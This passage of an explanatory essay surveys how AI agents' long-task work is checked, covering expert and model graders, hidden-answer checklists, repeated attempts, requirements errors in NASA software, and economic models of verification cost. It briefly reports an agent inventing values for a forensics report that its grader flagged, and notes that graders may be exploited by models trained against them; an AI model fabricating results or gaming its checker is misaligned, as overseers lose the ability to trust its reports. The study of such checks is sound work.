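Leaving out a major customer could matter most. Suppose one retailer buys 30% of the company's furniture and its contract ends next year. If the retailer leaves, the company loses €36 million of sales. If the company saves 60 cents in costs for every euro of lost sales, its profit falls by €14.4 million, leaving it with a loss of €2.4 million and nothing to repay the bank with. Every total in the report would still be correct and every citation would still match. A checker that goes through the report claim by claim can't catch this because the report contains no claim about the retailer, but an experienced lender would ask who the biggest customers are.

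### Comparing AI work with a professional's

When a task has no answer key, researchers can ask people to compare an agent's work with a professional's version of the same job. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, collected from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering drawing.

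The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Each grader worked in the same occupation as the person who set the task. Graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained their rankings. Besides accuracy, they often considered structure, style, appearance and relevance. Some could probably guess which work came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

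Patwardhan and colleagues used human graders because they found the tasks too complex to grade automatically with confidence. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the October 2025 results. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's, or better, in 47.6% of comparisons. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost its comparison, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. They considered about 29% of it unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases.

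The study also shows how much of an agent's speed the reading uses up. Suppose a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. Ignoring the few minutes the model needs, the average time is

R + (1 − w)H

where R is the time to review the work, H the time to do the task and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. Trying the model first saves time only if w is greater than R/H. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average and doing the task took 404, so the model has to succeed more than 27% of the time. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. It produced work 90 times faster than a professional, but after reviewing and redoing, the professional would have finished only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, the professional would have been slower than working alone. The estimate leaves out the cost of any serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

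OpenAI doesn't appear to have published human grading of 2026 models on these tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* includes newer models and rates each one by blind comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 led the leaderboard in June 2026 with 1,890 points, but the rating doesn't measure how often an expert would prefer the model's work to a professional's.

### Work that a client would accept

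*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar test with larger jobs. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers as samples of their past work. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animated videos, games and data analysis. People took 28.9 hours on average to complete a project, and the median was 11.5 hours.

An evaluator opens the client's brief, the input files, the professional's work and the agent's work on a website that can display dozens of file types. The professional's version serves as the reference. Within a fixed time, the evaluator inspects whatever seems important and gives the agent's work one of three ratings, with a written reason:

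- a reasonable client would not accept it, because it meets the brief less well than the reference or is of much lower quality;
- it meets the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it;
- it is also better than the reference overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that a client would accept.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a rubric for each project. They found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They also thought automated systems couldn't yet assess such work, because doing so often requires operating complicated software and learning about the subject on the job.

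The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. But high agreement was easy to reach because almost all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. As agents improve and more of their work becomes borderline, the agreement rate will be a better test of the evaluators.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Some of the improvement may come from the set-up, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications,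 and a second agent that criticised their drafts as a demanding client would. The July results don't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

In GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took professionals longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with task length, because agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some much longer ones in minutes.

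Neither benchmark covers all of a professional's work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved talking to people or took time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking.

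### When a model does the reading

A model grader could make these comparisons far cheaper. OpenAI trained one for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked the better of two pieces at random would agree 50% of the time, so the model's agreement above chance was about a quarter lower than the experts' (16 points compared with 21). OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

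The Center for AI Safety had a more worrying result. It built an agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. Then they tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model grader |
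|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the grader passed were false passes, and at least 56% for Opus 4.8, even if the grader accepted every project that people accepted. The grader still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help developers see whether a new model is better than an old one, but a client can't rely on it to decide whether to pay for a particular piece of work.

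One project shows what such a grader can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a grader has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect the geometry, work that agents still do badly.

### Putting expert judgement into a rubric

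Grading is easier for a model if an expert has already written a rubric and weighted each criterion. The model checks the criteria one at a time, and the score is the total weight of those that the work meets.

For the loan report, the lender could add the criterion "warns that one retailer buys 30% of the furniture". A model can easily check for this warning. The difficult part was knowing that it belonged in the report, and the expert did that when writing the rubric. If the rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, a report without the warning can still score 97%. A good point that the expert didn't foresee earns no credit.

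Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, treat long tasks as partly checkable. Their grader, Sauron, applies a rubric to an agent's finished files and to the record of its actions. In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. Sauron then checks the work in four steps:

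1. A small model groups the criteria that need the same evidence. For example, two of the 30 criteria here depend on data from the same bank account.
2. An investigating model searches the files and the record, and proposes factual claims. It finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. A separate check compares each claim with its source. Software compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, another model sees only the claim and the passage that should support it.
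4. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, and Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the report fails that criterion.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. Two people independently judged the 2,586 criteria and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the criteria the agent had failed, and 94% of the failures it reported were real. The whole test cost about $298, or 12 cents per criterion. A grader that read only the agent's final reply did much worse.

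Sauron's verdict differed from the human verdict on 65 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about what the criterion meant. Sauron often applied the literal wording where people thought the agent had done enough. The error rate was only 2.5% per criterion, but each task had about 26 criteria. If the errors were independent, about half of the tasks would have at least one wrong verdict, which matters if a task must meet every criterion to pass.

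Sauron removes most of the reading needed to check each attempt, but people still led the writing of the criteria and checked them for mistakes and ambiguity. A bank that wants only one loan report would therefore do better to have its expert read it. Developers also can't yet assume Sauron is safe to use in training, because nobody has tested it against a model that has learned to exploit it.

### Facts hidden from the agent

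Whoever sets up a task sometimes knows the answer and can give it to the grader without showing it to the agent being tested. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used this approach to produce over 10,000 tasks in 200 software applications. AI agents installed each application and filled it with data. A coding agent then extracted facts from the set-up files or looked them up online, and the grader used these facts to write and apply a checklist.

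In one task, an agent must add up a drone operator's flight time for October 2023. The grader is given the answer, 135 minutes, which is the sum of a 45-minute flight and a 90-minute flight, and is told that the other flights in the database are distractions. In a medical task, the grader may be given the location of the tumour in a scan.

On 60 runs, this grader's verdict matched a person's 93.3% of the time. A model that judged the whole run without a checklist agreed with the person 81.7% of the time. Model-written scripts that inspected the final result agreed only 43.3% of the time, mostly because they couldn't read the data. The grader also looks for shortcuts. In a digital forensics task, it found that an agent had invented values for its report instead of copying them from the screen. It flagged 21 high-scoring runs for shortcuts, and 15 of them did involve one.

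The hidden facts need auditing too. In one task, an agent must find the radius of a planet that blocks 1.4% of its star's light. The grader's answer is 1.79 times the radius of Jupiter, but the calculation in its notes, the star's radius multiplied by the square root of 0.014, gives about 1.84. An agent that calculated correctly would be about 3% away from the grader's answer, and a strict grader might fail it.

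Aggarwal and colleagues checked all 200 tasks in their hardest set by hand and refined those that weren't set up properly. Their method therefore has people audit each task instead of reading each attempt. It can cover a report on invented company accounts, because the task's creator can plant a risk and see whether the agent finds it. Nobody has a list of a real company's risks to check a report against, so the method doesn't extend to real accounts.

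### Ten attempts at the same report

VeriHarness, which Zhang and colleagues describe, checks work without a rubric or a hidden answer. A model attempts the task ten times, then compares its attempts and tests their claims against the source files.

Counting votes among the attempts is unreliable, though simpler. Zhang and colleagues examined attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from banking, consulting and law. Even when all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time; a model can misread a document the same way in every attempt. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

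VeriHarness therefore divides the checking between separate sessions of the model. One session resolves disagreements between the attempts. In the revenue example, it checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. Another looks for errors that all the attempts share, and finds that the currency should be euros. A third uses both sets of findings to choose the best attempt and plan the corrections.

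Across five benchmarks, this raised average scores by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Opus 4.8. On the banking, consulting and law tasks, Opus 4.8's score rose from 35.8 to 47.5, so a client would still have reason to read the result. Shared errors remained the main weakness. When all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing the best of them gained only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 when they differed. In about 70% of the shared errors the model missed, it had checked an earlier, correct step and stopped before reaching the mistake.

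Finding a shared error requires an idea of what might be wrong. People first supplied this as a library of checks, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. The model later wrote a better library by studying its failures on practice tasks. The benchmarks' graders had identified those failures, and some graders used rubrics written by experts, so expert judgement was still involved, but long before delivery. A library that included "look for dependence on one customer" might catch the missing retailer in the loan report. Without that check, ten attempts could easily all leave out the retailer.

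The attempts are fairly cheap to produce. Zhang and colleagues generated about 26,000 for a little over $100,000, or roughly $40 for ten, not counting the cost of checking them.

### Readers who have just done the work

Reading is also quicker for someone who already knows the task well. One proposal is to have engineers grade agents on jobs the engineers have just finished themselves. Its supporters are trying this out on software projects.

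Before starting a job, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a rough note of what the job should achieve. The engineer saves the result after finishing. An AI model turns the note into a full specification and drafts criteria for a model grader, and the engineer checks that they make sense. An agent then does the job from the saved starting point. The engineer can read the agent's version and decide whether it could have replaced their own, or leave the grading to the model.

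The supporters expect each grading to take the engineer less than 5% of the time needed to create the task, including the time spent on the original job. In GDPval, where the graders were usually new to a task, the first review took 27% of the time needed to do it. For a 404-minute job, 5% would be about 20 minutes and 27% about 109. But the 5% is a guess that nobody has tested on a large number of tasks, and the time saved may shrink as the engineer forgets the details. Engineers may also mark an agent down for choosing a different approach from their own.

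With this method, the expert still has to read the work, but the reading takes less effort. The method only works for jobs that a person has already done, so it can show how good an agent is but can't check a new report. Its supporters accept that strategy documents and exploratory research would still be hard to grade, even for someone who had just written one.

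## Errors in the requirements themselves

If a client asks the wrong question, a grader who compares the report with the client's request will accept it for answering that question. Tests have the same weakness, because they check a program against written requirements, which may not match what the user needs.

### Verification and validation

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the aerospace company TRW, drew the usual distinction between verification and validation. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), he wanted developers to find problems early, while they were still relatively easy to handle. According to his definitions, as reproduced in UC Irvine course slides, verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation checks whether the finished software complies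 with the software requirements.

These definitions are easy to confuse because both mention requirements. Boehm also expressed the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes because they are clearer. A developer doing verification asks "am I building the product right?", and one doing validation asks "am I building the right product?"

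Suppose a clinic wants to offer appointments that patients cancel to people on its waiting list. The manager writes that the software must text each patient 24 hours before the appointment and free the slot if the patient replies to cancel. A programmer builds exactly that. But people on the waiting list need two days' notice to get time off work, so most of the freed slots stay empty and the software fails validation, even though it passed verification by meeting the written requirements.

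### Why tests repeat a wrong requirement

A tester working from the clinic's requirements books an appointment for 10:00 on Tuesday and confirms that the text goes out at 10:00 on Monday. The tester can add a thousand more cases, including leap years and the night the clocks change, and each pass is further evidence that the text goes out 24 hours ahead. None of these tests can show that 24 is the wrong number, because the tester and the programmer took it from the same sentence in the requirements.

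The tests also reject a correction. If the programmer talks to a receptionist and changes the 24 to 72, every test of the sending time gives a false fail, even though only the corrected version would help the clinic.

Course notes from BYU make the general point that a team can verify each stage of a project and still build the wrong product. A mistake in the requirements will pass through every stage even when the functional specification satisfies the requirements, the design covers the specification and the tests cover the design.

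An AI agent that writes both the code and the tests from one brief is in the same position as the clinic's programmer and tester. Verkor's agent sometimes produced a slow processor when its brief left out a performance target. Similarly, a proof kernel will accept a valid proof of a formal statement that nobody intended. Finding such mistakes requires information from outside the specification, such as what the receptionist knows about the waiting list.

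### The Voyager and Galileo errors

In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a study of why dangerous software errors survive until late in a project. She examined the software for Voyager and Galileo, NASA's probes to the outer planets. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a later review with the same title as her paper, sets out her results.

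Lutz examined errors that engineers had found during integration testing, when they combined the parts of the software, and system testing, when they tested the whole. She counted an error as safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Voyager had 87 such errors and Galileo had 122. For each one, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake that led to it, and the flaw in the way people worked that made the mistake likely.

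She sorted the faults in the programs into four groups:

- **Behavioural faults.** The software did something, but not what the requirements called for. These made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, or about 45 and 57 errors.
- **Operating faults.** The software left out an operation it needed, often a check that incoming data was reasonable.
- **Conditional faults.** A condition or limit had the wrong value. Of all the conditional faults, 73% were safety-related.
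- **Interface faults.** The software interacted incorrectly with another part of the system.

Operating, conditional and interface faults together therefore made up 48% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 53% on Galileo.

Lutz traced the interface faults overwhelmingly to poor communication between a development team and other people, often systems engineers, and rarely to poor communication within a team. Programmers might not know how a piece of hardware behaved because nobody had documented it, or might not have heard that an interface had changed.

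The main cause of behavioural, operating and conditional faults was that people had failed to recognise or understand the requirements. If a programmer misreads a correct requirement, a tester who reads it properly can write a test that catches the error, but tests based on the document won't check for a requirement that nobody wrote down. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements, so both situations were common.

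Lutz also found that safety-related errors more often came from inadequate requirements, while other errors more often began in the design phase. Safety-related functional faults were more than twice as likely to be associated with imprecise or unsystematic specifications.

The engineers found all these errors by testing. Integration and system tests can expose some mistakes in the requirements because they bring together parts whose makers made different assumptions. A test of a single part can't do this if the part meets its own specification.

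The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander may have been due to an error in the requirements. According to course notes from the University of Washington, each module of its software worked as specified. The module for the last 40 metres of the descent assumed that a variable would be in a particular state when it took over, but a bounce in the landing legs had changed it. The software shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second. The notes don't settle whether the specification, the code or the testing was at fault, so counts of requirements errors depend partly on how researchers classify such cases.

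Newer research on spacecraft and aircraft also finds that many errors are omissions. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that the builders of complicated systems keep discovering requirements after the system is in use, however good their initial process was. Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, sorted software failures by type for NASA and attributed 40% of the errors to missing code and none to a compiler, programming language, operating system or development tool.

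A programmer can forget to implement something the requirements clearly ask for, so missing code doesn't always mean a missing requirement. But NASA connects missing logic with situations nobody anticipated. It recommends testing with real sensor hardware, under conditions as close as possible to flight, and with many abnormal events. It also warns that software is more likely to behave wrongly than to stop responding, so a monitor that only checks whether a system responds would miss most failures.

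### The cost of finding an error late

Engineers have long believed that a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix if nobody notices it until late in the project. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) called errors that survive until late in development by far the most expensive kind. This seems obvious, since changing one sentence in the requirements after the program exists may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

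The best-known figures come from Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. In one widely copied chart, fixing a requirements error takes about 40 times as much effort in acceptance testing, when users try the software, as in the requirements phase. Another chart shows a hundredfold increase on large projects before the software is delivered.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind this belief and found only nine sources based on real projects. Nearly every later citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, and the original data points were no longer available. One report on NASA projects listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only Boehm's contained real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

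Some of the older evidence also showed that the cost of fixing an error does not always rise steeply over the course of a project. Boehm himself had found a slower rise in small projects. At NASA's Johnson centre, certain non-critical errors took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had timed their work and recorded when they introduced each error and when they removed it. The table gives the median number of minutes per error:

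| Error introduced in | Removed in the first review | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

No increase in the dataset comes close to fortyfold. The only statistically significant one was for errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The researchers divided all the time spent in a phase of checking by the number of errors it removed. This tends to overstate the time taken by an error found in a slow test run late in the project, which makes the lack of a larger increase more convincing.

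A smaller effect could still exist. Requirements errors show the largest increase in the table. The slowest tenth of them took at least 42 minutes to fix in the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing. Individual times varied so much that a doubling or tripling could easily not be statistically significant.

The data also leaves out the cases that matter most for validation. Menzies and colleagues reported only combinations with at least 30 errors, which excluded requirements errors found in acceptance testing, and they had no data from after delivery. Half of the projects lasted 61 days or less, and all of them used a management method from the Software Engineering Institute, where two of the researchers worked. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the old rule doesn't always hold, and suggest that it may still hold for very large systems or may have weakened as programming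 tools improved.

Repair time also leaves out the harm an error does before it is fixed. The clinic's programmer can change 24 to 72 in a minute, whether the mistake comes to light in the first week or after a year, but after a year the clinic has lost a year of appointments. AI agents may make even large repairs quick, as the 11-day port of Bun suggests, but they can't recover what a user lost in the meantime.

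### From 20% to 71% without a new mistake

Better testing can make requirements errors look like a growing problem when their number hasn't changed. Suppose that a project starts with 100 errors, of which 20 are in the requirements and 80 in the implementation. Tests remove 90% of the implementation errors, leaving 8, and none of the requirements errors. The share of the remaining errors that lie in the requirements is

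20 / (20 + 8) ≈ 71%

It was 20% before testing. The project has gone from 100 errors to 28, and nobody has made a new mistake in the requirements.

With R requirements errors, M implementation errors and a share d of the implementation errors removed, the general formula is

R / (R + M(1 − d))

If the tests removed 99% of the implementation errors, the requirements share would be 96%. A better programmer who made 40 implementation errors instead of 80 would leave 4 after the original tests, and the requirements share would be 83%. As AI agents get better at writing and testing code, a larger share of the remaining faults will come from their instructions, even if people write instructions as they always have.

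This effect limits what the older studies can show. Glass found that most persistent errors in large projects were errors of omitted logic, with code less complex than the problem required. But he chose errors that had survived earlier checks, and the errors Lutz studied had also lasted until integration or system testing. A high share of omissions or requirements errors at that stage doesn't show that they were common at the start.

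Selection explains less well why the safety-related errors Lutz studied had different origins from the other errors. Both kinds had survived to the same stages of testing, so the difference must have another cause unless the earlier checks treated them differently.

### Whether longer tasks leave more unsaid

A separate claim is that longer tasks lead to more requirements errors, because no one can write down every choice in advance. The clinic's reminder needs one decision about timing, while a complete booking system also needs rules for late arrivals, double bookings, interpreters, children whose parents are separated and much else. An agent has to guess whatever the instructions leave out.

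If an agent guesses each choice the requirements leave open correctly 95% of the time, and the guesses are independent, it has a 60% chance of getting 10 choices all right and a 0.6% chance of getting 100 all right. But a longer task also gives the agent more chances to make implementation errors, so the number of requirements errors could grow while their share of all errors stayed the same.

A long task can still leave few choices open. Some of the MirrorCode programs would take an engineer weeks or months to rebuild, but the agent can answer almost any question about how they should behave by running the original.

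Incomplete instructions are common in some collections of tasks for AI agents. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarises the results, the screening behind OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) flagged 38.3% of the tasks, or about 650, as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that could unfairly reject a valid solution. Some tasks had both problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that many descriptions had several valid interpretations but the tests accepted only one.

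GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the screened ones. The screening removed tasks with unfair tests as well as those with vague descriptions, so the figures don't show how much the vague descriptions alone had lowered the score.

SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, also has underspecified prompts. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* lists them among the four main problems. The audits of the two benchmarks used different methods, so comparing their results wouldn't show whether longer tasks are vaguer.

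Newer experiments deliberately leave gaps in the instructions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which examines when an agent on a long task should ask for clarification, reviews several of them. One, *LHAW* (2026), created 285 underspecified versions of long tasks, varying four kinds of information, and found that models differed widely in how they sought clarification. In this research, agents generally do worse with incomplete instructions and recover part of the loss when they can ask questions.

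These experiments can measure how much a gap in the requirements harms an agent's work. Because the researchers decide which gaps to create, the experiments can't show how many gaps people leave when they assign a month of real work.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues (2025) that agents risk catastrophe unless the number of times they ask for help grows in proportion to how long they work. The proof supports the idea that long tasks need continuing contact with a person, but it is about avoiding the worst outcomes and doesn't show how many gaps ordinary instructions contain.

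No study appears to have measured how the share of requirements errors changes with task length. It is plausible that longer tasks leave more requirements unstated, but this claim rests more on reasoning than on data.

### Questions, prototypes and user trials

A clarifying question is the quickest remedy when the agent can identify what information it lacks. If answering takes the user 5 minutes and a wrong guess would waste 4 hours of their time, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is more than 5/240, or about 2%. If the user could correct the guess in 2 minutes, the agent should never ask. HiL-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Elfeki and colleagues, therefore penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

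It also matters when an agent asks for clarification. If it asks at the start, it hasn't yet built anything that depends on the answer, but it may not know which choices the task involves. Later it can ask better questions, though a surprising answer may mean redoing work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that existing benchmarks for long tasks don't vary when the agent gets its clarification, so there has been little evidence on the best time.

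The person who answers the agent's questions has to know what the work is for, but doesn't have to be a technical expert. Even then, questions only fill gaps that the agent notices, and they don't correct something the user wrongly believes. If the agent asked the clinic's manager when to send the reminder, the manager would say 24 hours, just as in the written requirements.

A prototype can reveal a mistaken belief because it gives people something they can see and react to. A receptionist who tried an early version and saw tomorrow's slots opening up might say that nobody on the waiting list could take them. BYU lists prototypes as a way to validate software, along with frequent builds that users can try, usability tests, and trials of early releases. AI agents make prototypes much cheaper to build, but people who know the work still have to spend time on each one, and someone has to notice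 when they hesitate or work around the software.

User trials rely less on anyone foreseeing problems. If the clinic used the software for a month, it could count the slots that stayed empty. This outcome check takes little expert time beyond deciding what to count and working out why the number is high. But it is slow and noisy, like other business results, and it works only where failure during the trial does little harm.

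Spacecraft engineers can't test a Mars landing with real users, so they depend more on experts who look for problems in advance. Lutz mostly recommended this kind of work. She wanted engineers to identify hazards early, study the interfaces between the software and the rest of the system, and encourage informal communication between teams. Such reviews can remove many errors before there is a program to test. In the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, developers found and fixed 44% of the errors before coding began.

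Lutz also recommended writing requirements for defensive design, such as how the software must respond to an impossible sensor reading or an overflow. An expert has to think of these conditions, but anyone can then test whether every later version of the software handles them, with almost no extra work.

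## How the cheaply checkable share changes as tasks grow longer

On a longer task, an agent has more chances to make mistakes, and its instructions may omit more. If longer tasks are also harder to check, experts will have to read a growing share of what agents produce. Whether they are harder to check depends partly on what people count.

### What the share is a share of

Suppose a team completes 100 tasks, of which 90 take an hour each and ten take 40 hours each. A cheap outcome check is enough to judge 80 of the short tasks and two of the long ones. The cheaply checkable share is therefore 82% of the tasks but only 33% of the hours (160 of 490). Both figures combine short and long tasks, so neither shows how the share changes with length. To see that, the team has to calculate the share separately for each length, which gives 89% for the one-hour tasks and 20% for the 40-hour tasks.

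The share of tasks that are easy to check also depends on where the tasks come from. Researchers usually build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can score, so nearly all benchmark tasks are easy to check. AI companies favour such tasks in training too. Jobs in the economy are much more varied, and many are mostly physical work that no software agent can do.

An employer deciding how many expert readers to hire would do best to count hours of agents' work, while a developer deciding what to train a model on cares more about how many kinds of task have a checker.

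### Why METR's tasks can't settle the question

METR's time-horizon suite can't show how common checkable tasks are at different lengths, because METR selects tasks that can be scored automatically. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that code scores every one, so the checkable share is 100% at every length. METR (2026) has since expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The new tasks make the time horizon more precise, but METR still selects for automatic scoring.

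Automatic scoring also leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements, because code must be able to read the answers. Kwa and colleagues list other ways their tasks differ from real work. For example, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. They rated their longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

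METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an algorithm can't score success in most jobs. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors added on METR's website that AI companies can train on anything a computer can grade. A fair benchmark therefore needs tasks that are more realistic than the ones the companies have built for training, and such tasks are hard to build.

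Critics of benchmarks also argue that the bias gets worse with length. They say long software projects contain more work where the goal is unclear or where it is hard to tell whether the agent has met it. Such work rarely gets into a benchmark because grading it takes too much effort. If they are right, an eight-hour benchmark task is less typical of eight-hour work than a one-minute task is of one-minute work, and long time horizons overstate what agents can do. This is plausible, but the critics haven't measured how much long work is hard to grade.

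One researcher looked for evidence that ease of checking affects how well models do on the tasks in METR's suite. He had GPT-5.4 explore each of the longer tasks and rate it on about 25 traits, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score. He then compared four leading models' performance on each task with what the task's length predicted. The traits explained very little of the difference. Only one trait, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, was statistically significant in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on only one of three measures.

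That doesn't show that checking is unimportant, because the confidence intervals were wide and every task in the suite can be scored automatically. Without other kinds of tasks for comparison, the results reveal little about whether checking matters.

### An economic model of checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the most detailed theoretical case that checking will fall behind. They use "verify" for any way in which people establish that an agent's output is good, including reading and validation. In the simpler version of their model, each task has two costs:

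cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the available computing power and reusable knowledge. The wage is w, the feedback delay t is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and S is the verifier's experience. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result if that costs less than a budget, B. This gives four kinds of task:

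| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Agents work and people check them | Agents work unchecked |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work | People do the work and nobody can easily check it |

The cost of automation falls quickly because computing power keeps growing. Human experience grows slowly, and automation may reduce it, because people become experts partly by doing routine work. If agents take over junior jobs, fewer people will learn enough to check the agents. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the total time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If that time halves, experience eventually halves, and every check costs twice as much at the same wage.

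In an invented example, let the wage and the budget both be 1, experience (S) be 10, and the feedback delay be 20 times the difficulty, i. People can afford to verify the easier half of all tasks. If K is 0.4, firms automate the easiest 40% of tasks and can verify all of them. If K doubles to 0.8, firms automate 80% of tasks but can still verify only the easier half of all tasks, which is 62.5% of those they automate. If experience then falls to 8, people can verify 40% of all tasks, which is half of the automated ones.

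The share drops from 100% to 62.5% only because harder tasks have longer delays in this example. Catalini and colleagues allow any relation between difficulty and delay. If the two were unrelated, people could verify half of the automated tasks however much computing power grew, though the loss of experience would still reduce that share.

Task length doesn't appear in either formula. Catalini and colleagues link it to verification by saying that agents are moving towards tasks with longer horizons and higher stakes, where verification becomes the scarce resource. But the length of a task and its feedback delay can be very different. A compiler can find errors in a program that took a year to write, while an investor may wait ten years to find out whether a decision made in an afternoon was right.

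Other assumptions also make checking look like a bottleneck. The formula charges the expert's wage for the whole delay, on the grounds that the expert is liable until the result is known, though the expert can usually do other work in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues also count any check that becomes automatic, such as a unit test, as part of doing the work, so human verification is by definition only the checking that nobody has automated. They treat the wage and the budget as fixed in this version, and don't estimate the share from data.

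They do suggest ways to slow or reverse the decline. Better monitoring can reveal a failure sooner, which reduces t, and simulated practice can replace some of the experience junior staff used to get on the job. They are wary of having AI check AI because models can share blind spots, in which case the measured share of verified work would rise while more bad work got through.

### A project as a series of days

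A simpler model includes length directly. Suppose that a fraction g of projects has an end-to-end checker, such as a reference program, that can judge the finished result whatever its length. Any other project is cheap to check only if every single day's work is. If each day's work is cheap to check with probability s, the share of k-day projects that are cheap to check is

g + (1 − g)s^k

With g = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the share is 91% for a one-day project, 63% for five days and 21% for twenty. For very long projects it approaches 10%, because only those with an end-to-end checker still count toward it.

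These values are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If s is 0.99, the share at twenty days is 84%. Among one-day projects, 91% are cheaply checkable with the lower value of s and 99% with the higher one, so someone who looked only at those projects might not think the difference important.

The model also assumes that the days are independent, so that a day of work that is hard to check doesn't make another such day more or less likely. There are at least three ways this could be wrong:

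- Hard-to-check days may come in runs, such as a week of design work. Suppose that 90% of days are still cheap to check, but a cheap day has a 98% chance of being followed by another.
- Projects may differ. Suppose that in half of the projects without an end-to-end checker, every day is cheap to check, and in the other half each day has an 80% chance.
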